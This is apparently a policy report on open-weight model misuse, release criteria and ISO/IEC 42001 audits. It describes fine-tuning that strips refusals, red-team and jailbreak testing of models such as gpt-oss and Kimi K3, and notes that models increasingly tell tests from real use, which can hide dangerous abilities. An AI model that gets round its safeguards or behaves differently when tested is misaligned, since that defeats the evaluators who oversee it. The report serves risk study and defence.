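Some developers, including Meta with its Llama models, avoid the conflict by writing the policy into a custom licence. Enforcing it would still be difficult. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website links to without making sure the user has noticed them. The provider would also have to discover the breach and find the person responsible.

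Use restrictions give a company's lawyers a reason to stop a doubtful project and a hosting site grounds to remove a model. But sites can struggle to find the models that break their rules, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Chae and colleagues propose making people acknowledge the terms before downloading, which would improve the legal position and might discourage casual abusers.

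### Who is responsible for an altered copy?

Suppose a fraudster retrains the model to write scam messages and uploads the result under a new name. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users can run such a copy without modifying anything. The provider therefore has to consider what the most capable downloader might do, even if very few downloaders could alter a model.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not settle who is responsible for the altered copy. A certified company that changed and re-released the model would have to assess its own version as a producer or provider, but the standard places no duties on a fraudster without a certificate. The original provider might argue that the altered model is no longer its system, since A.10.2 concerns responsibilities within an organisation's own life cycle. That argument seems fair if the fraudster added the harmful skill himself. It is less convincing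 if he only removed refusals from a model that could already write the messages, because the provider could have foreseen that change and tested for it.

Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that commercial distributors of open-weight models should bear proportionate legal responsibility for foreseeable harms. Companies that re-release a model for profit would then have a reason to check it, but the proposal would not affect someone who posts an altered copy for free.

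Restrictions on use also tend to disappear as people build on each other's models. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, studied a snapshot of 2.14 million model repositories on Hugging Face. They followed 133,812 descendants made by retraining, merging or otherwise adapting 1,916 models whose licence information contained ethical-use restrictions. The share of descendants with visible evidence of such restrictions halved about every 1.31 steps of adaptation. On the fitted curve, that share is about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

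By the seventh step, public information was enough to determine which restrictions applied for only 9% of the models. Xu and colleagues measured only what people had disclosed, so this does not mean that the restrictions had lapsed in law or that anyone had misused the models. But a developer who wanted to obey the original terms might be unable to find them. They found that making uploaders declare the terms for each model would help even with moderate enforcement, whereas rules that only passed on a parent model's licence would need near-complete enforcement. A hosting site could require these declarations, but a single provider could only ask for them in its licence.

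### What should release criteria contain?

The provider therefore has to guard against misuse mainly when it decides whether to publish, rather than through the monitoring, repairs and account closures available for a hosted service. Publication is also irreversible. Control A.6.2.5 applies when the provider makes this decision, but the criteria suggested in its guidance are general, such as passing tests, meeting performance targets, completing user testing and obtaining managers' approval. A provider could satisfy all of them without considering what a poisoner might do with the model.

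A provider that takes deliberate misuse seriously would first write down which attackers it has in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes describing them by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and other infrastructure, money and time. Zhang compares this step to recording the plan for a medical trial before seeing the results. If a provider chose its attacker after seeing the results, it could pick one who had failed.

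The provider would then set criteria for the model that attackers could make from its weights, as well as for the one it is publishing. Tests of the original model alone can be misleading. Suppose that testers send 300 harmful requests and the model refuses every one. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of that result would still be

0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%,

so the test can't confidently exclude failure rates below 1%. Someone with a downloaded copy and the same failure rate would succeed about once in every 100 attempts, and nobody could close his account. He might also retrain the model so that it stopped refusing. Tse and colleagues consider it necessary to measure dangerous capabilities after adversarial fine-tuning. In their framework, full release is appropriate only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for maliciously altered versions too.

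The criteria should also address marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. If a model only repeats what is cheap and easy to get elsewhere, withholding it prevents little harm. But the comparison can hide a gradual rise. If five successive releases each increased the number of people capable of an attack by 10%, every provider could call its own contribution small, yet the total would have risen by 61%:

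1.1^5 ≈ 1.61.

Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing the cumulative trend from time to time and retesting when a developer changes a model's training data, available tools or release method. Under this advice, a provider that moved from hosted access to open weights could not rely on its old test results.

The criteria could also require the provider to release the model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then offered wider hosted access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write this account of its own conduct, but the sequence is sensible because the company could have stopped at any point before publishing the weights. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement of release policy by the AI developer Thinking Machines, also favours staged releases and support for defenders.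 Stages reduce risk only if some result would make the provider stop, so the criteria should specify that result in advance.

Someone outside the product team should have the power to refuse a release. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require this, but a provider can. According to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*, Meta said in 2026 that its independent directors would have authority over the safety criteria for future model releases. This is not quite a veto over a particular release, but it makes it harder for a product team to relax a criterion just before a launch.

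The provider should record why it thinks the release is justified. Ziosi and colleagues note that in safety-critical industries this often includes showing that nobody could reasonably reduce the risk further before deployment. For an open-weight model, the provider would have to explain why neither hosted access nor filtering dangerous material out of the training data was a reasonable alternative. Some AI developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. The problem is worse for published weights because the provider can't specify the setting in which they will be used.

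Strict criteria have drawbacks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that closing access to open-weight models only moves the security problem to places that are less visible and harder to govern. Researchers and network defenders also lose a tool they could inspect and adapt. These drawbacks are good reasons not to apply the same criteria to every small model, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety and the risks of each context. The drawbacks are weaker reasons to publish a model that gives real help with a nerve agent, because a provider can give defenders access without giving it to everyone.

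ISO/IEC 42001 leaves all these choices to the provider. But once a provider that has adopted A.6.2.5 makes something a condition of release, it must ensure that the condition is met before it publishes. If it publishes with the condition unmet, an auditor can record a nonconformity, and clause 10.2 requires the provider to correct it and deal with the consequences.

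## What is known about the misuse of open-weight models?

A provider setting release criteria that cover malicious users needs to know what those users do with published models and what they could do. There is good evidence about what the models can do, especially in hacking, where government institutes now test some new models within weeks of launch. There is much less evidence about actual crimes.

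### Recorded misuse

Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That finding covers general-purpose AI as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of this activity involves downloaded open-weight models.

*Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article about a pilot study by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, cites the organisation's tracker of more than 30 real terrorist plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the tracker links them to more than 70 deaths. The totals do not separate open from closed models, and the use of AI in an attack doesn't prove that the attacker needed it.

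If a fraudster runs a model on his own computer, investigators may have no logs, only the scam messages, and they may not be able to tell what wrote them. A short list of proven cases is therefore weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

Altered models are easier to observe. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that people have removed the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release, and that they share the altered copies on the same sites as the originals. Downloading an altered copy doesn't prove bad intent, but a provider can reasonably expect someone to make one.

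The other evidence comes from laboratory tests. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, testers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. Roughly a third of the responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return. How much danger this represents is hard to say. The testers asked each question once and did not argue with refusals, so a persistent user might have got more help. But nobody tried to carry out the instructions, and an answer that looks useful to a grader may fail in practice.

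Two of the 27 models were copies with their safeguards deliberately removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Among the unaltered models, openness did not predict behaviour well, as the closed model Claude and the open-weight model Falcon3 ranked safest.

Some models may not need to be altered before they can be misused. According to an article in Just Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that tests AI models, found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. Comparable American models refused nearly all of these requests.

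### What could a skilled attacker make from a published model?

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could before the release. Other developers had estimated the possible harm from their open-weight models by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which gives little indication of what an attacker could turn the model into.

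The team imagined an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They trained one copy to stop refusing requests, and it soon refused almost none while keeping its general abilities. They then trained copies to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking, and gave them tools such as a web browser.

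For biology, OpenAI compared the altered model with its own closed model o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, though on some tests the difference was within the margin of error. On four further tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It answered written questions very well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

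The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and neither model could complete an attack on any of the simulated networks without hints. Most of the altered model's failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon, which specialised training did little to fix.

OpenAI judged these results against its threshold for "High" capability, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability in either field. OpenAI then published the weights, and Wallace and colleagues say that their results contributed to the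 decision.

OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision itself, as ISO/IEC 42001 allows. But it was right to test a model that attackers could make, and it published enough for outsiders to criticise. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did, including their small training sets and fairly basic tools. They also warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open-weight models could reach High capability.

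### Does it help to remove dangerous knowledge before training?

If an attacker can train away a model's refusals, a provider might do better to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss, filtering out some hazardous content and roughly halving several biological training datasets. The result was discouraging, since the model's biology scores were about what its general ability would predict and similar to those of o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the same reduction.

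A more thorough attempt at filtering training data worked better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with documents related to biological threats removed. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

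O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant biology text, over 10,000 updates to the weights. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after ordinary training. Attackers can usually undo those added safeguards within a few hundred updates.

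O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is still not many for a determined attacker, because someone who can manage 100 can probably manage thousands. They think getting good data could be harder than running more steps. They took their text from a collection of biology, chemistry and hacking material that cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But nobody yet knows how much data an attacker would need.

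The method has other limits:

- A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied along with a question. Another safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the information.
- The models had 6.9 billion weights, so gpt-oss-120b is about 17 times larger. Filtering may work differently in larger models.
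- The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They did not measure whether anyone could make a weapon.
- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general behaviour, such as producing abusive text.

A provider with several kinds of misuse to consider may find that filtering training data helps with only some of them. Filtering might keep a model from learning how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but it is unlikely to stop a model from writing a convincing scam message, which takes no rare knowledge. The provider also has to filter before training, so a team that first considers misuse shortly before release is probably too late to do it.

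### How far behind are open-weight models?

An open-weight model can give attackers something new only if it is more capable or cheaper to use than what they already have. The most capable models have consistently been closed, but the gap between them and open-weight models has narrowed. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured the gap in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and a longer exercise called "The Last Ones". The exercise is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

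Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the long exercise, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, stalling at step 11. The institute had previously found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged closed models by 6 to 10 months. Refusals hardly hindered the testers.

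CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives similar results for hacking and a slightly larger gap for overall ability. CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro found that it lagged the leading American models by about eight months, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Open-weight model | What testers measured | Lag behind closed models |
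|---|---|---|
| Leading models of late 2025 | 39 benchmarks combined into one index (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) | About a year or slightly less |
| Models released January to September 2025 | Hacking (UK AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability (Digital Watch, reporting CAISI) | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability (CAISI) | About 6 months |
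| GLM-5.2 | Hacking across several benchmarks (CAISI) | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Long attack on a simulated network (UK AISI) | Just under 7 months |

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when the best models are improving quickly. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), four days before the planned release of the model's weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 real flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

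Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so a well-run company would be a harder target. But many small companies have poor security, and criminals can choose to attack those.

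Closed models have improved again since then. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network UK AISI had built. The gap measured in July may therefore have widened. If it hasn't, attackers could have open-weight models with similar skills by mid-2027.

### What the gap implies for weapons

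The lag matters because some closed models may already help people develop weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

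CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released five months after ChatGPT Agent. It would be a little surprising if an open-weight model at that level were much worse at biology than the closed models of mid-2025, unless its developer filtered the training data thoroughly.

That is only an inference from general ability. In CAISI's biology test, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models did, but the test measured only how often and in how much detail it answered, not whether the answers were correct. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. A precautionary rating does not prove uplift either, since a would-be poisoner also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Experts still find it difficult to assess how much the material barriers hold people back.

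The reassuring results for gpt-oss apply to a model from 2025, so a provider planning to publish a model as capable as GLM-5.2 can't rely on them. The provider would need to run its own biology and chemistry tests to learn whether the conclusion still holds.

### Judging each release by the last one

OpenAI argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little marginal risk, because another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests.

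Providers can more easily argue that a release adds nothing as each new model raises the baseline for the next. Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 in the simulated attack, and its developer published the weights less than six weeks after GLM-5.2 came out. A provider releasing a model in August could compare it with Kimi K3 and claim to have added nothing, although the same model would have been a clear advance in June.

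Measurement error makes the problem worse. Suppose that each new open-weight model scores 2 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, and that the test can't reliably detect differences of less than 3 points. No provider could tell that its model was more dangerous than the one before. After ten releases, however, the score would have risen by

10 × 2 = 20 points.

Some of the tests that Wallace and colleagues used had margins of error several points wide, so a series of small increases in risk could realistically go unnoticed and add up to a dangerous level. To prevent this, they recommend also considering absolute risk, meaning the total danger from a model regardless of what else is available. A provider could also compare each new model with the same old one, so that gradual increases show up.

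The choice of baseline can also bias the result. For biology, OpenAI compared its altered gpt-oss model with a version of o3 that did not refuse, as a rough upper limit on what an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3. The public never had that version, so if o3's safeguards worked at all, attackers had less help available than the comparison assumed, and gpt-oss added more than the comparison showed. But OpenAI did not retrain the rival open-weight models for harm, which probably understated what attackers could already do with them and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. These two choices bias the result in opposite directions, and it isn't clear which has the larger effect.

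Marginal risk depends on cost as well as ability. A full run of UK AISI's network exercise cost about $85 with the closed model Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 71 with DeepSeek's model, although each would probably get less far. A cheaper new model could therefore make attacks more common even if it had no new abilities.

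Adding one more similar model also makes removal less useful. If a hosting site takes down a dangerous model, determined users can find it elsewhere, but many casual abusers will give up, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Taking down one model achieves much less if five others on the site can do the same thing.

### The benefits of open release

A provider deciding whether to publish should also consider what people would lose if it didn't. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most universities, small companies and poorer countries can study or adapt one only if somebody else publishes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the examples of adapting models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking.

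Privacy is another strong argument for open-weight release. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patients' records to another company. UK AISI adds that an open-weight model is a dependable base to build on, because its developer cannot change or withdraw it. This also means that a provider cannot recall a dangerous model.

Open weights also help people who work on safety. In an article from August 2025, UK AISI calls them "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI" and says that they make the market less concentrated and let many more people test models for flaws. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that other researchers could look for weaknesses in the method. A cheap model that finds flaws in software is useful to network defenders as well as attackers, provided that the defenders find and repair the flaws first.

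*Guardrails Under Test* warns that open release could be catastrophically irreversible, but it does not argue against publishing weights. It describes open models as among the most valuable developments in the field, partly because they let countries without a leading AI developer run capable systems under their own laws. It calls for research into safeguards that nobody can remove without ruining the model.

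Developers also have commercial and political reasons to publish model weights. Moonshot AI had to stop accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once it published the weights, other companies could run the model for customers Moonshot could not serve. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the French developer Mistral presents open weights as a way for France to gain sovereignty in AI. Such motives give a provider a reason to estimate the public benefits of release generously, though they don't make those benefits less real.

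To justify publishing a model that gives real help with weapons, a provider would have to show that its extra benefit over the weaker models already available outweighs its extra risk. A provider that uses the marginal-risk argument should apply the same comparison to benefits.

### Can a provider predict misuse and measure it before release?

Some deliberate misuse of a capable open-weight model is predictable, whatever "foreseeable" means in law. People have repeatedly removed the safeguards from published models and shared the modified versions, and criminals already use AI. OpenAI planned for malicious fine-tuning before it released gpt-oss. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers (in their reports) and government testing teams now treat a major terrorist attack with AI help as a credible concern. A provider can also predict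 that fraudsters will use a model that writes messages well and that hackers will use one that is good at finding software flaws.

Weapons misuse is harder to predict because few attempts have been recorded. A provider can reasonably expect someone to ask an altered model for help with a nerve agent, but it is much less certain that anyone will get far enough to hurt people.

Before release, a provider can measure the capabilities of its model and of copies altered to be harmful, as OpenAI did. The joint test of Kimi K3 shows that outsiders can also measure hacking ability before the weights are public, if the developer first offers the model as a hosted service. However, the published government evaluations of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not include altered copies. CAISI calls its results on GLM-5.2's safeguards a lower bound because they cover only misuse through prompts.

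A full study like OpenAI's would be too expensive for many providers, and few have biologists who can write the tests. A smaller company could still test a copy of its model that no longer refuses harmful requests, and pay outside specialists to examine the most dangerous subjects. This testing would miss some of what a wealthy attacker could achieve, but it would be far better than measuring how often the released version refuses.

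No test before release can measure how much harm will follow, because that also depends on the number of attackers, their skill and the quality of other people's defences, none of which the provider controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that pre-deployment results do not reliably predict real-world risk, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities. Better tools developed after release may also make the same weights more capable. A provider should therefore record its results as the minimum an attacker could do on the test date, and allow a margin for what its testers missed.

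## What have certified developers shown, and what would an auditor check?

IBM's Granite language models are the first open-weight family from a major developer to be covered by an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. They come closest to testing how the standard applies to misuse of published weights, although outsiders have only IBM's account of the audit.

### IBM's Granite certificate

Gauthier and Leist, who both work for IBM, write in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM's certificate covers the AI management system for its Granite language models. Schellman was the certification body, and the process took under three months. IBM publishes the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, and Gauthier and Leist report more than 30 million downloads.

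IBM's certification therefore covers open models and isn't limited to a hosted service. It's unclear whether "language models" in the scope includes the Granite models IBM also releases for images, speech and time series.

IBM has described the audit result in two ways. Gauthier and Leist report "zero non-conformities", while Le Hors and Leist, in *IBM's Open Source AI Security Baseline Framework*, report zero *major* ones. Both can be true, but "zero major" would be an oddly modest description if the audit found no minor ones either. Leist co-wrote both articles, so the difference may be careless wording, though only the audit report would settle it.

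Schellman looked at more than policies. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* contains IBM's answers for the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers scored developers on how much they disclose. IBM told the researchers that Schellman had direct access to Granite's training data for the audit. Apart from IBM's subsidiary Red Hat, no other outside organisation had such access. An auditor could use this access to check IBM's data records, but the access doesn't show that anyone at Schellman tried to misuse a model.

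IBM's publicity is less precise than its description of the scope. David Cox, IBM's vice-president for AI models, welcomed "ISO 42001 certification for our flagship Granite models". The ISO/IEC 17021-1 rules that NABCB reproduces bar a company from referring to its certificate in a way that implies the certification body has certified a product. Gauthier and Leist state the scope correctly in the same article, but a customer reading quickly could still conclude that Schellman had approved the models themselves.

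### What does IBM disclose about misuse?

IBM scored 95% on the Stanford index, 23 percentage points ahead of the next developer, according to IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*. The index measures disclosure rather than safety. IBM earned a point, for example, for stating that it does not coordinate evaluations of Granite with government bodies. Its answers are more useful as evidence because admitting such gaps did not lower its score.

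The answers show that IBM expects some deliberate misuse. Its policy for its open-source Granite models covers "critical misuse incidents", which it defines as uses that lead to material real-world harm. Its examples are malicious misinformation and foreign-backed cyberattacks. Staff aim to respond within 48 hours, and senior executives decide whether the harm is material. IBM may publish the incident but doesn't have to.

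Before a release, IBM considers seven risks: explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal data. It measures them with AttaQ, a set of test prompts that it has published, on which a higher score is safer. If a model's average across the seven categories is below 0.8, IBM holds the release until it has improved the model. This is a clear criterion with a consequence attached, which many developers lack. Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct, an older model, passed it:

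(0.85 + 0.87 + 0.85 + 0.86 + 0.86 + 0.84 + 0.81) / 7 ≈ 0.85.

But an average can hide one bad category. With the other six scores unchanged, the score for harmful information could have fallen from 0.86 to 0.52 and the model would still have reached the threshold:

(5.08 + 0.52) / 7 = 0.80.

None of the seven categories is specifically about cyberattacks or weapons, though "harmful information" may include some of both. The lack of a cyberattack category is surprising, because IBM's own incident policy gives cyberattacks as an example of critical misuse. Stanford's sample answer to the same question, which IBM had, also lists cybersecurity and bioweapons design.

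IBM also works on preventing jailbreaks. It paid two outside companies for red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Robust Intelligence used automated attacks, and HiddenLayer manually tested a Granite vision model. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* describes attacks on the language models that adapt over several turns of conversation. IBM Research says staff write training examples based on about 80 policies for how Granite should answer questions about sensitive topics. IBM publishes separate filter models, called Granite Guardian, that detect jailbreak attempts.

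These public accounts don't describe any test of a maliciously fine-tuned copy, like the one OpenAI ran for gpt-oss, or any measurement of weapons uplift. The audit file may still contain them, since a company has good reasons to keep the details of a weapons test private. IBM may instead have recorded an argument that such a test was unnecessary. The Granite models it described to Stanford had between 7 and 30 billion parameters, and IBM calls them small models for lower-risk uses. Small size is a reasonable ground for scoring weapons uplift as unlikely, but a weaker ground for scoring fraud that way, because fraud takes less skill.

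IBM also does less to prevent misuse on its hosted platform, watsonx.ai, than hosting allows. IBM told Stanford that it doesn't monitor or log what customers type into the models there, and that it has no usage data from any distribution channel. Without those records, IBM lacks much of the evidence it would need to notice a fraudster, though business customers value the privacy and can pay for tools to monitor their own use. The platform's terms forbid customers to create malware or spread false information, but IBM relies partly on customers to report their own high-risk activity.

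When IBM answered Stanford, its programme for reporting flaws let outsiders submit harmful responses from a model but excluded any obtained through an adversarial attack or misuse. IBM was planning a separate programme that would pay people for attacks that got past Granite Guardian, with rewards of up to $100,000 in total over the first year.

It isn't clear how much of this work is part of the certified management system. Gauthier and Leist describe stress-testing against real-world threats as going "beyond certification requirements". IBM's trust page lists red teaming under security and the certificate under governance. But Le Hors and Leist present a public checklist for open-source AI projects based on the practices IBM uses to implement its internal management system, and they credit those practices with keeping Granite secure and robust.

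No clause of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a particular stress test, so IBM did more than the text demands. But if IBM included stress-testing in its risk treatment plan, clause 8.3 requires IBM to carry it out, and an auditor may ask for the results.

### How do other certified developers compare?

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate, also from Schellman, on 13 January 2025. It describes the certificate as independent validation of a framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, and mentions testing to verify that systems "behave as intended". The announcement doesn't mention misuse by outsiders. Anthropic says the certification "builds on" earlier safety work, including its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. This suggests that the certification and the policy are connected, but doesn't show whether Schellman examined the policy.

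The announcement also doesn't specify which products the certificate covers. In a support article, Anthropic lists the certificate for commercial products such as Claude for Work and its developer interface, and refers readers elsewhere for the consumer versions. A customer would have to read the certificate to find out whether it covers the free chatbot.

OpenAI's *Security & privacy* states a broader scope for its management system, covering "consumer and business AI products and models", with OpenAI as both producer and provider. That could include the gpt-oss models, but the description doesn't name them, and "consumer and business" might refer only to what OpenAI sells. OpenAI describes adversarial testing under a separate heading on model development. An auditor would want a record like OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, but OpenAI doesn't present that study as part of the certified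 system.

| Developer | Stated scope | Are open-weight releases in scope? | How the developer presents misuse testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Management system for the Granite language models | Yes | As work beyond what certification requires |
| Anthropic | Listed for commercial products | Not applicable, since Claude's weights are private | As earlier work that certification builds on |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business products and models | Unclear | Under a separate heading |

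Some certificates cover a hosted service that runs other companies' models. Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* reports that Microsoft's certificate covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, which include OpenAI models. The certificate can reassure a bank that uses a model through Azure, but it has little bearing on someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

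The policy institute CEPA lists Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses among the other certificate holders, and notes that a certificate doesn't guarantee that Claude cannot be misused. CEPA calls ISO/IEC 42001 AI's "first global trust mark". That fairly describes how companies use the certificate, but customers could easily read too much into the phrase because the auditors' work is narrower than it suggests.

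### Who does the audit, and what do they look at?

Schellman and other certification bodies work under ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI. According to the rules as reproduced by NABCB, each auditor must have worked full-time for at least four years in IT or data protection, and for at least one year with AI. Auditors also need experience auditing management systems and 24 hours of relevant training.

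Two of the competence rules could help with misuse. The audit team must collectively know about AI impact assessment, especially the guidance in ISO/IEC 42005, which covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. When there are signs of serious harm to people, the team must also be able to trace them back to the relevant part of the client's management system. For example, if newspapers report that fraudsters are using a provider's model, the auditors should know which assessments to ask for.

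The rules do not specifically require anyone on the team to understand chemistry, weapons or jailbreaking. The team can bring in a technical expert, who may advise but not audit. Through 2027, a lead auditor can qualify with experience of three information security audits instead of the three ISO/IEC 42001 audits otherwise required. Someone with that background may concentrate on attacks against the provider and overlook misuse of the model.

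The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the management system's design and documents and decide whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check that the system works and that the company follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They must use interviews, observation, and a review of documents and records. They may also use other methods, so an auditor could ask to watch an engineer run a jailbreak test, but no rule requires auditors to test the model themselves.

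For a published model, an auditor might start with the impact assessment and follow its findings through the risk assessment, the treatment plan, the test report and the manager's approval. If the approval is dated before the test report, she has found a discrepancy that takes no expertise in chemistry to notice.

Auditors look at samples, so they can miss a bad file. Suppose that a company has 40 impact assessments, that two of them omit misuse, and that an auditor picks eight at random. The chance that she sees neither of the two is

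(32/40) × (31/39) ≈ 64%.

A sensible auditor would start with the public general-purpose model, because it can do the most harm, rather than choose systems at random. She would leave lower-risk systems, such as a tool that sorts holiday requests, for a later year.

ISO/IEC 42006 also makes it harder for a company to leave its model-release team out of the certified scope. The certification body must ensure that the scope includes "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system" and that the risk assessment covers connections to services or activities that are only partly in scope. An auditor certifying a chat service could therefore ask about the decision to publish the same model's weights. The company might reply that the published model is a separate AI system, and the requirements don't clearly exclude that answer.

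Before the audit, a company can tell the certification body that some records are too sensitive to show. These could well include records of tests of nerve-agent knowledge. The certification body must then decide whether it can audit the system adequately without them. If it can't, the audit cannot go ahead until the company grants suitable access.

Auditors can record that an assessment omits foreseeable misuse, but they may not advise the client on how to fix it, for example by recommending a particular test or filter. The certification body may not sell its certification clients consulting on AI management, information security or risk management, and someone who did not carry out the audit must decide whether to certify. These rules matter because companies often return to the same certification body. Gauthier and Leist describe IBM's relationship with Schellman as long-term.

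### Three audit files

An auditor who finds a problem must record it as a nonconformity against a specific requirement and identify the evidence. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. Before granting a certificate, the certification body must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity, but for a minor one it only has to accept the company's plan to correct it.

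Three hypothetical providers have each published the weights of an equally capable general-purpose model. The first provider's file doesn't mention misuse, the second's covers it in one line, and the third provider tested for it and treated the risk. Small differences in the first two files, or a failure by the third provider to act on its tests, can change the correct audit finding.

| What the file contains on misuse | Should the auditor record a nonconformity? | Against which requirement? |
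|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Clause 6.1.4 |
| Users' mistakes and shortcuts, but no crimes | Yes, on the broad reading of "foreseeable misuse" | Clause 6.1.4 |
| "Users could misuse the model. Risk accepted." | Yes, because it identifies no consequences | Clause 6.1.4 |
| "Someone could use the model to make a nerve agent and kill many people. Likelihood 1, severity 5. Risk accepted." | Only if the provider can't support the score, or no authorised manager accepted the risk | Clause 6.1.2 or 6.1.3 |
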